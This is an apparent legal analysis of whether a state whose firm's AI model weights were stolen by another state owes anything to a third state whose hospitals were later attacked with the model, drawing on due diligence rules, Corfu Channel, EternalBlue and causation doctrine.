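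The Manual is less helpful to State C on timing. According to CCDCOE, the duty in Rule 6 covers how a state responds to an operation it knows or should know about, and includes no general duty of prevention. On this reading, State A would not breach Rule 6 merely by having weak security rules before the break-in. If its agencies watched State B copying the file and did nothing, the rule would be much closer to applying, though State C would still have to show that the copying affected its own rights.

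### The United Nations wording

Paragraph 13(c) of the 2015 report by the UN group of governmental experts sets out a general norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed using information technology. Paragraph 28(e) adds that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory to commit such acts.

The first passage is broader than the second, which on its own might suggest that the experts had private hackers in mind. The first covers internationally wrongful acts, which under the ILC Articles are by definition attributable to a state, so it must include those of foreign governments. In 2021, a later UN group removed most of the doubt by explaining that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to use technology within its territory for wrongful acts.

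Both passages use "should" rather than "must". The 2015 group listed the first among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Governments that deny a binding duty often cite this, but a voluntary norm can exist alongside a legal rule with similar content. Canada, for example, says that the group's wording does not prevent states from recognising a binding rule.

### Which governments accept the duty

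CCDCOE has collected governments' official positions up to February 2024. Most of these governments accept a binding due diligence duty in cyberspace, and many of those expressly extend it to harm by other states.

| Government or body | Binding duty in cyberspace? | Position on harm by another state |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Included |
| Costa Rica (2023), Denmark (2023) | Yes | Included |
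| Germany, Italy, Norway and Romania (all 2021) | Yes | Included |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Included |
| Czech Republic (2024), Switzerland (2021) | Yes | Emphasis on private individuals, without excluding states |
| Australia (2020), Estonia (2021), Finland (2020), France (2019), Ireland (2023), Japan (2021), Sweden (2022) | Yes | General wording that does not exclude states |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | Not addressed |
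| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Not addressed |
| Israel (2020), United Kingdom (2021), United States (2021) | No | Not addressed |

The Dutch government says that if someone attacks the Netherlands through servers in another country, the Netherlands may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not anyone has established that a state was behind the attack. Norway likewise considers it irrelevant whether a third state or a private group conducts the operation, and whether the attackers are physically present or working remotely.

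Switzerland and the Czech Republic come closest to the view that due diligence covers only private actors. Both say that it applies "in particular" to private individuals whose conduct victims cannot attribute, or cannot clearly attribute, to a state. The Czech statement also mentions cases where there is too little proof for attribution. These statements describe when the duty is most useful, since a victim that can prove a government's involvement can pursue that government directly. They don't limit the duty to private conduct. If they did, a victim that could not identify its attacker would first have to prove that no foreign government was involved, and the duty would fail in the cases where these governments most want it to apply.

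The African Union's common position, which its Peace and Security Council issued in January 2024, goes further. It says that a state must not permit another state to use technology in its territory for wrongful acts against a third state, and that states must protect people and companies on their territory against unlawful cyber operations by foreign states. If State A accepted that position, it would have to take reasonable steps to protect its AI firm from State B's spies, at least if their intrusion was unlawful. State C would still have to show that State A owed this duty to other states and not only to the firm.

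Several governments that reject or doubt the duty are important hosts of AI companies or have capable intelligence services. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to establish a general duty of due diligence. But it also said that a state must take reasonable steps to address harmful activity coming from its territory once it is notified. Britain inferred from governments' references to a non-binding norm that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. New Zealand said that such a duty, if it exists, should require actual knowledge of the harmful activity.

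China said in a 2021 statement that no state shall knowingly allow its territory, or facilities and data under its government's control, to be used for activities that "undermine national security or interests". That is broader than the Court's wording, because an activity can damage a country's interests without violating its rights. But the statement does not clearly present this as existing law. Singapore asked for more clarity about what the duty covers and whether it has any practical use in cyberspace.

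State C's prospects therefore depend partly on who State A is. If State A were the Netherlands, State C could quote the Dutch position against it. If State A were the United States, State C would first have to prove that the duty exists, despite the doubts the United States has stated, or show that someone had warned State A and that the harmful activity came from its territory.

### Human rights law

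Human rights law covers harm by foreign governments more explicitly. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. In General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, the Committee said that a state must take appropriate measures to protect people from being killed by other states, international organisations or foreign corporations operating in its territory or in other areas under its jurisdiction.

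The Committee thus interpreted the Covenant as requiring a state to protect people from other states. If State B sent agents to kill someone in State A, State A could not excuse its police's failure to protect the victim merely because the killers worked for a foreign government. The Committee's comments are not binding, but the International Court of Justice has said that it gives great weight to the Committee's interpretation.

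This passage does not fit the hospital case well, because State B's service killed nobody in State A and the patients died in State C. Another sentence in the same paragraph of the comment would help State C more. It extends the duty to activities within a state's territory, including corporate activities, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. Training and storing a dangerous model could be such an activity.

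State A would answer that the impact was not direct, because it depended on a theft, a leak and an attack, each by a different party. It might also deny that the Covenant protects foreigners abroad. The United States has long maintained that a state owes Covenant rights only to people who are both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

### Neutral states in wartime

The law of neutrality has long dealt with foreign governments' misuse of territory. When two countries are at war, a neutral state must not let either use its territory or waters as a base against the other. The neutral state usually has to watch for a foreign navy or army. Much of this law would make no sense if states owed diligence only over the conduct of private persons.

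Article 25 of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in naval war requires a neutral state to exercise "such surveillance as the means at its disposal allow" to prevent violations in its ports and waters. All neutral states therefore have the same kind of duty, but it demands less of a state with only a small harbour garrison than of one with a large navy.

An earlier dispute shows how due diligence applies when the foreign force is stronger. In September 1814, while Britain and the United States were at war, British boats attacked the General Armstrong in the harbour of Fayal, in the Azores, which belonged to neutral Portugal. The General Armstrong was an American privateer, a private ship licensed by its government to fight. Its captain, Samuel Reid, beat off the boats but scuttled the ship the next day when a British warship moved in. The United States claimed compensation from Portugal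 for failing to protect the ship.

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, then president of France, arbitrated the claim and rejected it in 1852, mainly because Reid had resorted to arms without first asking the Portuguese authorities for protection. In his view, this released Portugal from any duty beyond peaceful intervention. He also cited the weakness of the island's garrison, but did not excuse Portugal on the ground that the attackers belonged to the British navy. He assumed that a neutral can owe protection against a foreign state's forces, and considered what Portugal could do and how Reid had behaved.

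State C could use the award only by analogy, because neutrality law applies during wars between states and State B stole the weights in peacetime. A licensed warship in a neutral port also has a recognised claim to protection that State C's hospitals lack. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that sovereign equality altogether rules out a duty to prevent harm by another state.

### The argument from sovereign equality

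The case for limiting the duty to private actors is that a state has authority over them but not over other states. State A can license and inspect its own companies and arrest people who break its laws. If it lets them harm a neighbour, it has failed to use an authority that international law gives it. But State A and State B are legally equal, so neither can give the other orders, and State A's courts generally cannot try State B for its official acts. On this view, State C should complain to State B, which controls the spies, rather than to State A.

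A small country that tried to stop a great power's intelligence service could face sanctions or more serious retaliation. It would be harsh to make that country compensate a third state because it did not take that risk.

Some official positions support parts of this argument. Israel warned in 2020 against borrowing due diligence from environmental law, where a state usually controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant. It said that cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Japan would consider a state's capacity to influence the attackers, as the International Court of Justice did in the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case. State A may have considerable influence over a hacker it funds, but very little over State B's intelligence service.

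State A's duty concerns its own territory and means, so it does not depend on control over State B. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania only had to send a warning about the mines, which it could do without any authority over the Yugoslav navy. Similarly, a state that learns of a foreign operation on its territory can shut down a server, warn the likely victims, share what it knows, or expel foreign diplomats who take part.

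State A's lack of control over State B therefore reduces what State A has to do, but is a poor reason to excuse it entirely. The African Union makes the same adjustment in cyberspace by requiring only measures that are feasible given the state's capacity. In the AI case, State A also has full authority over the firm that holds the weights, so it can require better security even if it cannot order State B's spies to stay away. Whether it must do so for State C's benefit is a separate question that sovereign equality does not answer.

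The sources favour the view that due diligence covers harm done by another state as well as by private actors. Many governments and the African Union have adopted this view expressly, and no position in the CCDCOE collection excludes harm by another state. The strongest remaining objection is that no international court has yet applied the duty to a cyber operation by an identified foreign state. Until one does, State C will have to rely on a 1949 judgment about mines laid by an unidentified party and on official statements that several powerful governments have not joined.

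### What State C would still have to prove

Even if the duty covers harm by foreign states, the Corfu Channel rule is hard to apply to stolen weights. The mines were in Albanian waters and exploded there. State B used State A's territory only to steal the file, and the attack on the hospitals may not have passed through State A's networks. State C would have to argue that the theft itself violated its rights, or that State A's duty still applied after the file left the country.

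Its best argument from the 1949 judgment would concern what State A did after discovering the theft. Suppose State A's agencies learned that State B had the weights, knew that the model could help attackers break into hospital systems, and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. This silence would resemble Albania's more closely than weak security before the theft would. The comparison would be stronger if State A also knew that the copy had leaked and that someone was preparing to use it against State C. Hospitals could use a warning to strengthen their defences, even though it would not recover the file.

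Knowledge would be hard to prove, and the thief's identity matters indirectly. Norway says a state is more likely to have failed in a duty to notice an operation if the attackers used well-known, easily detected malware than if they used sophisticated new tools. A foreign intelligence service is more likely than a criminal gang to have such new tools. State A may therefore have a better excuse for missing State B's operation than for missing a gang's, even though the same duty applies to both.

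State A's general awareness that spies want AI weights would not show that it knew about this theft. Ireland accepts that a state must take preventive measures when it knows of an identifiable risk that particular actors within its jurisdiction intend harmful cyber activities, but it also says that states disagree about how far the duty of prevention goes. A warning that named State B's intelligence service, the firm and the planned method would be much better evidence of knowledge than a report that frontier labs are vulnerable.

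That warning might be in a classified file. State C could ask a court to draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, as Britain did, but it would have less excuse for going in to collect the proof itself. Britain said it swept the Corfu Channel in November 1946 partly to secure the mines as evidence, and the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. A court might not be able to obtain the file either. When the Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October voyage, Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw conclusions from the refusal that went beyond what the events showed.

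## Can a state that was itself robbed owe anything to other states?

In the cases that shaped the law of due diligence, people used a state's territory as a base for harming others. In a weight theft, the target is inside the territory, and the harm begins later and elsewhere. State C therefore needs a rule that requires State A to guard something in its own territory to protect people abroad. Three existing rules come close: the rule against letting territory be used to injure other states, the duty to prevent transboundary harm, and the human rights duty to protect life.

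### Bases and targets

The best-known base case is the Alabama arbitration of 1872. Ollino's *Due Diligence Under International Law* recounts how the Alabama, a British-built cruiser disguised as a merchant ship, attacked 68 Union ships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, in which Britain was neutral. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal preferred the American view that a neutral government's diligence must be proportional to the danger its failure would create for the warring sides.

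State C could compare the stolen model to the Alabama, which did its damage at sea under other people's command. But the Confederates ordered the ship from a willing British yard, and American diplomats warned the British government while the yard was still building it. State A's firm, by contrast, supplied nothing to State B, and State B hid what it was doing.

Due diligence also developed partly from the protection of foreigners. Claims commissions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held states responsible for failing to prevent or punish attacks on foreigners inside their borders. Those rulings would help a visiting engineer whom State B's agents injured during the break-in, but not patients in State C who had never been to State A.

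Jensen and Watts (2017), in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, describe the practical appeal of holding responsible the state from which the harm came. When a victim cannot act against the attackers, that state can serve as a "response proxy". This makes sense if the state can shut down the server the attackers are using, but State A cannot shut down a copy of the model on somebody else's machines.

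Scholars disagree about whether territory should matter this much when a state discovers a software flaw and keeps it secret. The legal scholar François Delerue argued that due diligence does not cover such secrecy, because an attack that later exploits the flaw does not come from that state's territory. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, would instead hold a state accountable for what it knows and can influence. A state that knows about a flaw can influence whether attackers elsewhere are able to use it.

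Kreuzer's reasoning is probably the best foundation for State C's claim, since State A could influence how hard the weights were to steal. But a duty based on influence is harder to limit than one based on territory, because states can influence many things that lead to harm abroad. Kreuzer himself concludes that governments do not yet have a binding duty to disclose software flaws.

### Letting territory be used to injure others

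Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue in 'Cyber Due Diligence' that the Corfu Channel rule applies online by default. They say the duty arises once a state knows, or should know, that an act contrary to another state's rights originates in its territory or passes through it.

Neither the theft nor the hospital attack fits this rule, because any rights the theft violated were State A's own and the attack came from outside State A. State C might reply that the theft made its hospitals less safe. Coco and de Souza Dias would not consider this enough, because they distinguish acts that merely affect another state's rights from acts contrary to those rights, and they put some cyber espionage in the first category.

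If the attackers had rented servers in State A, the rule would apply, but State C's claim would be about the servers. State C could make the same claim if the attackers had used their own model.

The rule would fit better if State B had stolen the weights to attack State C and then carried out the attack. A court could then treat the theft, which took place in State A, as the first step of a single operation against State C. State A would still have to know, or have reason to know, what was happening. In the hospital case, State B planned no such attack, so it is hard to treat the theft and the attack as one operation.

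Coco and de Souza Dias read the rule more broadly than the *Tallinn Manual*, which treats a general duty of prevention as technically unfeasible and a threat to privacy. They reply that the duty already varies with each state's capacity, so it never demands the impossible. On their reading, every state must have a reasonable minimum of laws and institutions, and a state with the technology to anticipate attacks must use it as far as human rights law allows. This would make State A's neglect of lab security easier to criticise, but a claim against State A would still lack an act that both took place there and violated State C's rights.

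### Preventing harm that crosses borders

The duty to prevent transboundary harm, often called the no-harm rule, comes from a dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, that damaged land across the American border. In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal declared that a state owes "a duty to protect" other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. Article 3 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

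Much of this helps State C. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, and it need not be serious. The Commission included activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many people would describe storing a frontier model that way. The activity can also be lawful, so State C would not have to prove that State B's espionage broke international law, which is a large advantage given how unsettled that question is.

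The articles fit this case poorly, first because the Commission limited them to physical harm to keep the topic manageable. Patient deaths are physical harm and lost records are not, but both resulted from software that strangers ran abroad rather than from any physical effect of the firm's work. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the customary rule is wider than the Commission's text. They point out that the Trail Smelter tribunal drew on earlier cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners as well as pollution. Others doubt that the rule extends beyond the environment.

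A more basic problem with the smelter comparison is that smoke drifts over a border by itself, whereas somebody had to take the weights. An explosives store is a closer comparison, because much of the danger lies in what a thief might do with the contents. There is little law on such downstream harm, even when nothing has been stolen. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives false health advice, it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible, even though that developer, unlike one whose weights were stolen, chose to release its model.

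Lawyers also disagree about what would count as a breach. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state breaches the no-harm rule only if it fails to compensate for the harm, so State C would first have to claim compensation from State A. The Commission called article 3 an obligation of due diligence, which suggests that negligence is itself the breach, and Kreuzer takes the same view.

Kreuzer also considers whether due diligence requires states, as targets of attacks, to protect their critical infrastructure for other countries' benefit as well as their own. In 2015 the UN group of governmental experts said that states should protect this infrastructure, and in 2021 its successor warned that damage to it can have regional and global effects. For example, an attack that closes one country's stock exchange may disrupt markets elsewhere. Kreuzer would limit any such duty to infrastructure that is internationally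 recognised as critical, since a failure of one city's transport is unlikely to affect anyone abroad.

State C could use the same reasoning, because State A's weak defences also endangered people abroad. But the comparison with a stock exchange is weak, because an exchange harms neighbouring countries when it stops working, and a theft doesn't stop an AI firm from working. State A could declare its AI firms critical infrastructure, but Kreuzer thinks that institutions a country designates on its own initiative are unlikely to involve other states' interests. The UN norm is also voluntary, and he finds it unclear which binding rule, if any, underlies it.

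### Protecting life

State C could more easily rely on the duty in the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 on the right to life, which covers corporate activities that foreseeably endanger people abroad. As Coco and de Souza Dias explain, a state breaches this duty by failing to take reasonable protective measures, whether or not anyone is harmed. State C could therefore show a breach without proving that better security would have saved the patients, though it would still have to connect the breach to the deaths to claim compensation for them. Weak measures can be a breach if better ones were available. States must also actively look for information about threats to life, so State A could not defend itself by saying it never examined its AI firms.

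Jurisdiction is difficult to establish because the patients were in another country. The Committee and at least one other human rights body have extended a state's jurisdiction to the foreseeable effects abroad of companies it hosts or controls. The Committee has gone further and based jurisdiction on a state's control over a person's enjoyment of a right, wherever that person is. Critics object that states lack governmental powers outside their territory. State A could fairly make that objection about the thieves and the attackers, but not about the firm.

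State C would also have to show that the danger was specific enough. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has referred to an immediate and certain risk, and a general worry that someone might misuse a stolen model would fall well short of that. The European Court of Human Rights does not impose a disproportionate burden on governments. Requiring a few wealthy firms to secure their servers seems a modest burden, but making them safe against a determined intelligence service may not be.

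### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. Their argument starts from the lack of scientific agreement about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and the wide acceptance that the risk is above zero. They invoke precaution because delay could have irreversible consequences. They find existing regulation inadequate, including the European Union's AI Act, which does not directly address extinction.

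If that argument is right, it should also apply to theft, at least for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Any serious regulation of such models would include security, because requiring a firm to build a model safely achieves very little if anyone can steal it and train the safeguards away.

But the argument is harder to apply to the hospital case. It bases precaution on the size and irreversibility of the harm, and ward closures and patient deaths, though terrible, are not on the scale of extinction. The uncertainty also differs, because scientists disagree about whether advanced AI can escape human control, whereas nobody doubts that a hacker with a capable model can attack a hospital, and State A is unsure only of what other people will do.

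The premises can also be disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle, and a government that rejects it as binding law will reject conclusions drawn from it. Even a general duty to regulate would not settle what State A owes State C after a particular theft.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest precedent involves EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool that the NSA built to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed to have hacked the Equation Group, a team that outsiders believed the NSA ran. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, gives two theories of how the tools got out. Someone may have broken into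 a server that the NSA used for attacks, or an employee may have left the tools exposed on a remote computer.

After discovering the leak, the NSA told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, and demanded $300 to release them. Accounts differ on whether the attackers were criminals or spies. Just Security's *WannaCry and the International Law of Cyberspace* estimates that the attack affected between 230,000 and 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service, which was not the specific target. Staff lost access to patient records, and hospitals cancelled operations.

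NotPetya, which used a variant of the exploit, followed within weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. CFR also says an Iran-based hacking group was using EternalBlue by February 2018, and asks whether states will start routinely reusing each other's leaked tools.

Many people blamed the NSA. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the US military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles. A former senior US official, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, said the agency had failed to build an environment that protected its secrets. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, called the attacks "undeniably NSA's fault" in the sense that they would not have happened this way without its exploit, but questioned whether that mattered. *Massive Cyberattacks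 Draw Attention to NSA-Made Weapons*, a report on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, said the White House did not want the discussion to be about who had made the weapons.

Legal blame was much rarer. When Washington and London formally accused North Korea in December 2017, Just Security's analysis examined the rules North Korea might have broken and did not discuss any American breach. The Wire, an Indian news site, considered American responsibility but concluded that the UN's cyber norms were far too weak to establish it. The United States had not carried out the attack, and international law does not prohibit espionage. No government appears to have brought a legal claim against the United States over the leak.

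That silence is weak evidence that governments saw no breach. Many of them keep exploits of their own and would not want to create a rule they might break themselves. Britain, whose hospitals suffered badly, is also a close American ally.

*Scenario 07* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit analyzes a similar case more fully. Unknown attackers steal hacking tools from a state's intelligence services and put them up for sale, and another state's military unit uses them in a ransomware campaign. The analysis finds it difficult to establish that the robbed state breached its duty of due diligence, because the leak was only a remote cause of the damage and the state no longer had sole control of the tools by the time of the campaign. International law also has no unqualified ban on even the deliberate transfer of hacking tools.

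These obstacles come from the same mismatch that defeats State C under the Corfu Channel rule. Under the toolkit's definition, a state breaches the duty only if it tolerates an act that takes place from or through its territory or its own systems and that would have been unlawful if the state had done it itself. The ransomware campaign meets only the second condition, because it did not come from the robbed state. The leak came from the robbed state's systems, but losing a tool, or even selling one, is not clearly unlawful.

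State C's claim over the model is weaker than a claim over EternalBlue in that the model was stolen from a private firm, not a state agency. The NSA is an organ of the United States, so its failure to guard the exploit was American conduct. It had also made the exploit to break into computers and chosen to leave the flaw open. State A did none of this, because a private firm built the model, mostly for ordinary uses, and guarded it badly. State C can therefore complain only that State A did not make the firm guard it better. Governments did not bring the stronger claim in 2017, so State C can hardly cite their practice to support the weaker one.

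The comparison favours State C in another respect. The NSA had an operational reason to keep its exploit secret, and governments defend such secrecy as a matter of national security. State A has no comparable reason to leave a private firm's weights poorly guarded. It may want to spare the firm expense or delay, but those are weaker excuses.

### The objection to blaming the victim

Many people will find the claim against State A perverse, because State B would have the model while State A would be sued after being robbed. State B could steal from a rival and leave it to pay part of the damages. The response-proxy reasoning makes this worse, since State C would pursue State A largely because State B is harder to catch. Jensen and Watts have warned that a cyber duty of due diligence could lead to more litigation and countermeasures between states. Here, State C might take countermeasures against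 a country that was also a victim.

The claim could also discourage states from disclosing thefts. A government that announces a theft tells potential claimants where the weights came from and prompts them to ask how the thieves got in, so its lawyers would advise it to say nothing. Since several versions of due diligence depend on what a state knew, officials might prefer not to investigate too closely.

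A state can be wronged and still wrong another state, so it is not necessarily perverse to hold a robbed state responsible. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine cupboard unlocked is a victim of the burglary, and may also have failed the people whom the morphine later harms. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania owed Britain compensation over the mines, while Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping them. The obligations that State B, the thief, owes to State A, the robbed state, are separate from any that State A owes to a third state, State C. The theft neither cancels State A's existing duties nor creates new ones, so State C still needs a legal basis for its claim. How much State A should pay when State B is more to blame is a separate question.

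The worry about disclosure is harder to dismiss. Its strength depends on whether State C is complaining about State A's conduct before the theft or after it.

### Failures before and after the theft

State A could have failed before the theft by setting weak security rules, inspecting poorly or ignoring warnings. The no-harm rule and the right to life are more promising grounds for a complaint about these failures than the Corfu Channel rule, because both can require vigilance before anything has gone wrong. In the EternalBlue case, the NSA's comparable failures were keeping the flaw secret and protecting the exploit poorly. Keeping a flaw secret is risky even without a leak, since researchers estimate that other people independently discover between 10 and 20 per cent of flaws.

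After the theft, State A could fail mainly by keeping quiet about what it has learned. *Scenario 07* treats the robbed state's failure to inform software makers as a separate omission, because a warning could have reduced the damage. Coco and de Souza Dias think reporting an incident and sharing information will often satisfy the Corfu Channel rule.

A general duty to warn is not yet firm law. Kreuzer finds that a duty to tell other states about software flaws is emerging but not binding, and reports that governments are reluctant to commit to notification in cyberspace. China, for example, regards reporting flaws between states as a confidence-building measure. State C could also cite article 13 of the Commission's articles on prevention, which says that states should tell the public likely to be affected by a hazardous activity about the risk and the possible harm. State C would then face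 the same doubts about whether those articles cover stolen software.

Warnings also work less well for weights than for exploits. The NSA had to warn only Microsoft, which could then protect everyone who installed its patch. Even so, two months later many users had not installed it, and the NSA had not told the public. No patch can disable a stolen model, and State A may not know whom the attackers will target. State A could still tell other governments what the model is good at, so that hospitals and power companies knew which weaknesses to fix first. The firm could give their security teams access to the original model to help find those weaknesses. Neither step would require State A to reveal how it had detected State B's spies.

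If State C complains only about silence after the theft, the claim encourages disclosure, because State A can meet its duty by warning others. A government that neglected security beforehand still has a reason to stay silent, since its warning may expose the neglect. State C would therefore be wise to separate its complaint about poor security from its complaint about the failure to warn. A government with strict security rules might hide a theft out of embarrassment, while one with poor rules might warn everyone the same day. The NSA's conduct over EternalBlue was closer to the second case, at least towards Microsoft, though how promptly it acted depends on when it learned that the exploit was among the stolen tools.

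## Does the thief's deliberate act break the causal chain or reduce what is owed?

Even if State C shows that State A breached a duty owed to it, State A can argue that it owes little or no reparation because other people caused the damage on purpose. State B's officers decided to steal the weights, and somebody else decided to attack hospitals with them.

If State C complains about State A's poor security, it has to prove that this failure led to the theft and that the theft led to the ward closures and deaths. Blaming the spies for the theft is a weak defence, since State A should have guarded against exactly that. State A has a much stronger defence on the harm to the hospitals, because a leak and a private group's attack came between the theft and that harm.

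### What a responsible state has to repair

Article 31 of the International Law Commission's Articles requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act. In the Chorzów Factory case of 1928, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a state that has broken the law must undo "all the consequences" of what it did, so far as it can. The Commission's commentary explains that injury includes both financial damage and moral damage, such as pain or the loss of loved ones. State C could therefore claim for the families' grief as well as the hospitals' repair bills.

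The Commission limits reparation to injury that results from the wrongful act and is "ascribable" to it, so "all the consequences" cannot mean everything that would not have happened otherwise. If a nurse loses her job when a ward closes, moves to another city and is hit by a bus there, nobody would hold State A liable for her injuries. Factual causation is necessary, and lawyers usually establish it with the but-for test, by showing that the damage would not have happened without the wrongful act. The damage must also not be too remote.

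The Commission did not define "too remote" but collected phrases that tribunals and the UN Security Council had used, including "proximate cause", "direct loss" and damage "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". It borrowed a remark from an English contract law textbook that no "single verbal formula" can solve the problem, and added that the causal requirement need not be the same for every breach. This accurately reflects the state of the law, but State A and State C can each quote parts of it to support their case.

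### Directness, foreseeability and purpose

*Causation Puzzles in International Climate Litigation* (Nollkaemper, 2024) finds that the International Court of Justice mostly combines the but-for test with a test of directness. In a dispute over Nicaragua's activities near its border with Costa Rica, the Court asked whether there was "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. The law of the sea tribunal has adopted the same wording for damage to the deep seabed. Nollkaemper explains that causation is direct if no intervening event breaks the chain.

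That explanation does not identify which events break the causal chain. State A would win at once if every deliberate act by someone else broke it, but the test would exclude hardly anything if no such act did. A court has to use some other idea to decide, and it does not always say which.

One such idea is foreseeability, meaning what a sensible government in State A's position could have expected when it failed to act. Lanovoy (2022), in *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, argues that this standard serves the law of state responsibility better than directness, although the courts have chosen directness. Foreseeability would suit State C, because a government can foresee a deliberate act as easily as an accident. But the result depends heavily on how specifically State C describes the event. Almost anyone could have foreseen that criminals would misuse a stolen AI model, but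 nobody could have foreseen that this group would get this copy and attack these hospitals.

The Commission also mentions the purpose of the breached rule and whether the harm was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a treaty required State A to inspect the firm's data centre for coolant leaks that might reach a shared river. State A skipped the inspection, during which an inspector would by chance have noticed State B's recording device behind a cabinet. The missed inspection was a factual cause of the theft, but the treaty was not meant to prevent theft. State C could therefore recover for pollution of the river, but probably not for the theft of the weights.

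Under the commentary, it also matters whether state organs caused the harm deliberately. This helps State A, which was at most careless, and could make State B's liability extend further than State A's even where both contributed to the same damage. But a lack of intent does not by itself excuse a careless state. If it did, a breach of due diligence would never lead to compensation.

### Why a theft does not excuse a failure to guard against theft

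A duty to guard something against theft is meant to prevent losses that thieves cause deliberately. If the thief's decision to steal always broke the causal chain, a state could ignore that duty for years without ever owing compensation for the resulting thefts.

The Alabama arbitration supports this. Britain had to pay for Union ships that Confederate officers deliberately attacked, because it had failed to stop their cruisers from leaving. Albania likewise owed compensation for mines that others had laid. In both cases, the deliberate conduct of others was the danger the state should have dealt with.

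State A may reply that its duty covered ordinary criminals and not a foreign intelligence service. This is a fair argument about the content of the duty. If a court decides that State A only had to require protection against ordinary criminals, and it did so, there is no breach and the court does not need to consider causation. If the court decides that State A should have required more, State A cannot make the same argument again by calling the spies an intervening cause.

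How the weights were stolen can still matter. Suppose State A wrongly allowed the firm to leave its servers unpatched, but State B got the weights by bribing an engineer who was entitled to copy them. The unpatched servers played no part in the theft, so State C could prove a breach but not a causal link. It would need to show that State A had also neglected the danger from insiders.

Harm from a very unusual method might also be too remote. In a March 2026 blog post, Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, considered the related case of a state that deploys an AI system which an adversary then manipulates, for example by slipping false material into the training data. He argued that the state cannot easily call the use of these techniques an unforeseeable intervening act, because security specialists know them well. In his view, only highly sophisticated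 or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

State A did not deploy the model, so the argument applies only in part, but it does apply to the break-in. If State B used a false identity to get a job at the firm, State A could hardly call that unforeseeable when AI companies warn their investors about it. State A would have a stronger argument if State B had recovered the weights through a physical effect that no engineer had thought possible.

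### The Naulilaa award

The link from the theft to the hospitals is harder to establish, because the people who did the damage were not the people State A should have kept out. The closest old case concerns a colonial border war. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, a German official and two German officers died in an incident at Naulilaa, a Portuguese fort in southern Angola. The governor of German South West Africa retaliated by destroying several Portuguese frontier posts, and in December a German force captured Naulilaa.

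Three Swiss arbitrators, Alois de Meuron, Robert Fazy and Robert Guex, decided in 1928 that these reprisals were unlawful. They found in their award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), that Portugal had not broken international law in the incident, that Germany had made no demand before attacking, and that the attacks were out of all proportion to the incident. Germany therefore had to pay in full for the people its troops had killed and the posts they had destroyed.

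Portugal wanted much more. After the battle its army had retreated far north, and local people whom it had only recently subdued revolted. Looting, massacres and fighting between communities followed, and a drought brought famine. Portugal had to send a large expedition in 1915 to retake the region. It accused German agents of inciting the revolt but could not prove it, so the arbitrators faced a question much like State C's, which was whether a wrongdoer must pay for damage done by independent people to whom its wrong had given an opportunity.

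They began with the Alabama arbitration, whose tribunal had refused to consider indirect losses, and noted that later tribunals had often compensated such losses. They reasoned that it would be unfair to leave a victim to bear damage that the wrongdoer had foreseen, and perhaps even wanted, merely because there were intermediate links in the causal chain, but that a wrongdoer should not pay for damage connected to its act only by an unforeseen series of exceptional circumstances, with outside causes it could not have expected.

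Applying this to the revolt, the arbitrators held Germany responsible for only part of the damage. The Germans should have expected trouble, because recently conquered people would naturally take advantage of a Portuguese defeat, but they could not have foreseen how far the revolt would spread. The Portuguese commander had made the revolt much worse by choosing to give up a large and fertile region. He retreated so far partly because his troops heard an explosion and thought the Germans were behind them. In fact, a Portuguese garrison had blown up its own fort on orders. He had also turned away a German officer who wanted to discuss how to prevent the revolt. Germany had to pay an additional sum for the indirect damage, but the arbitrators said they would keep it very limited because causes unconnected with Germany predominated.

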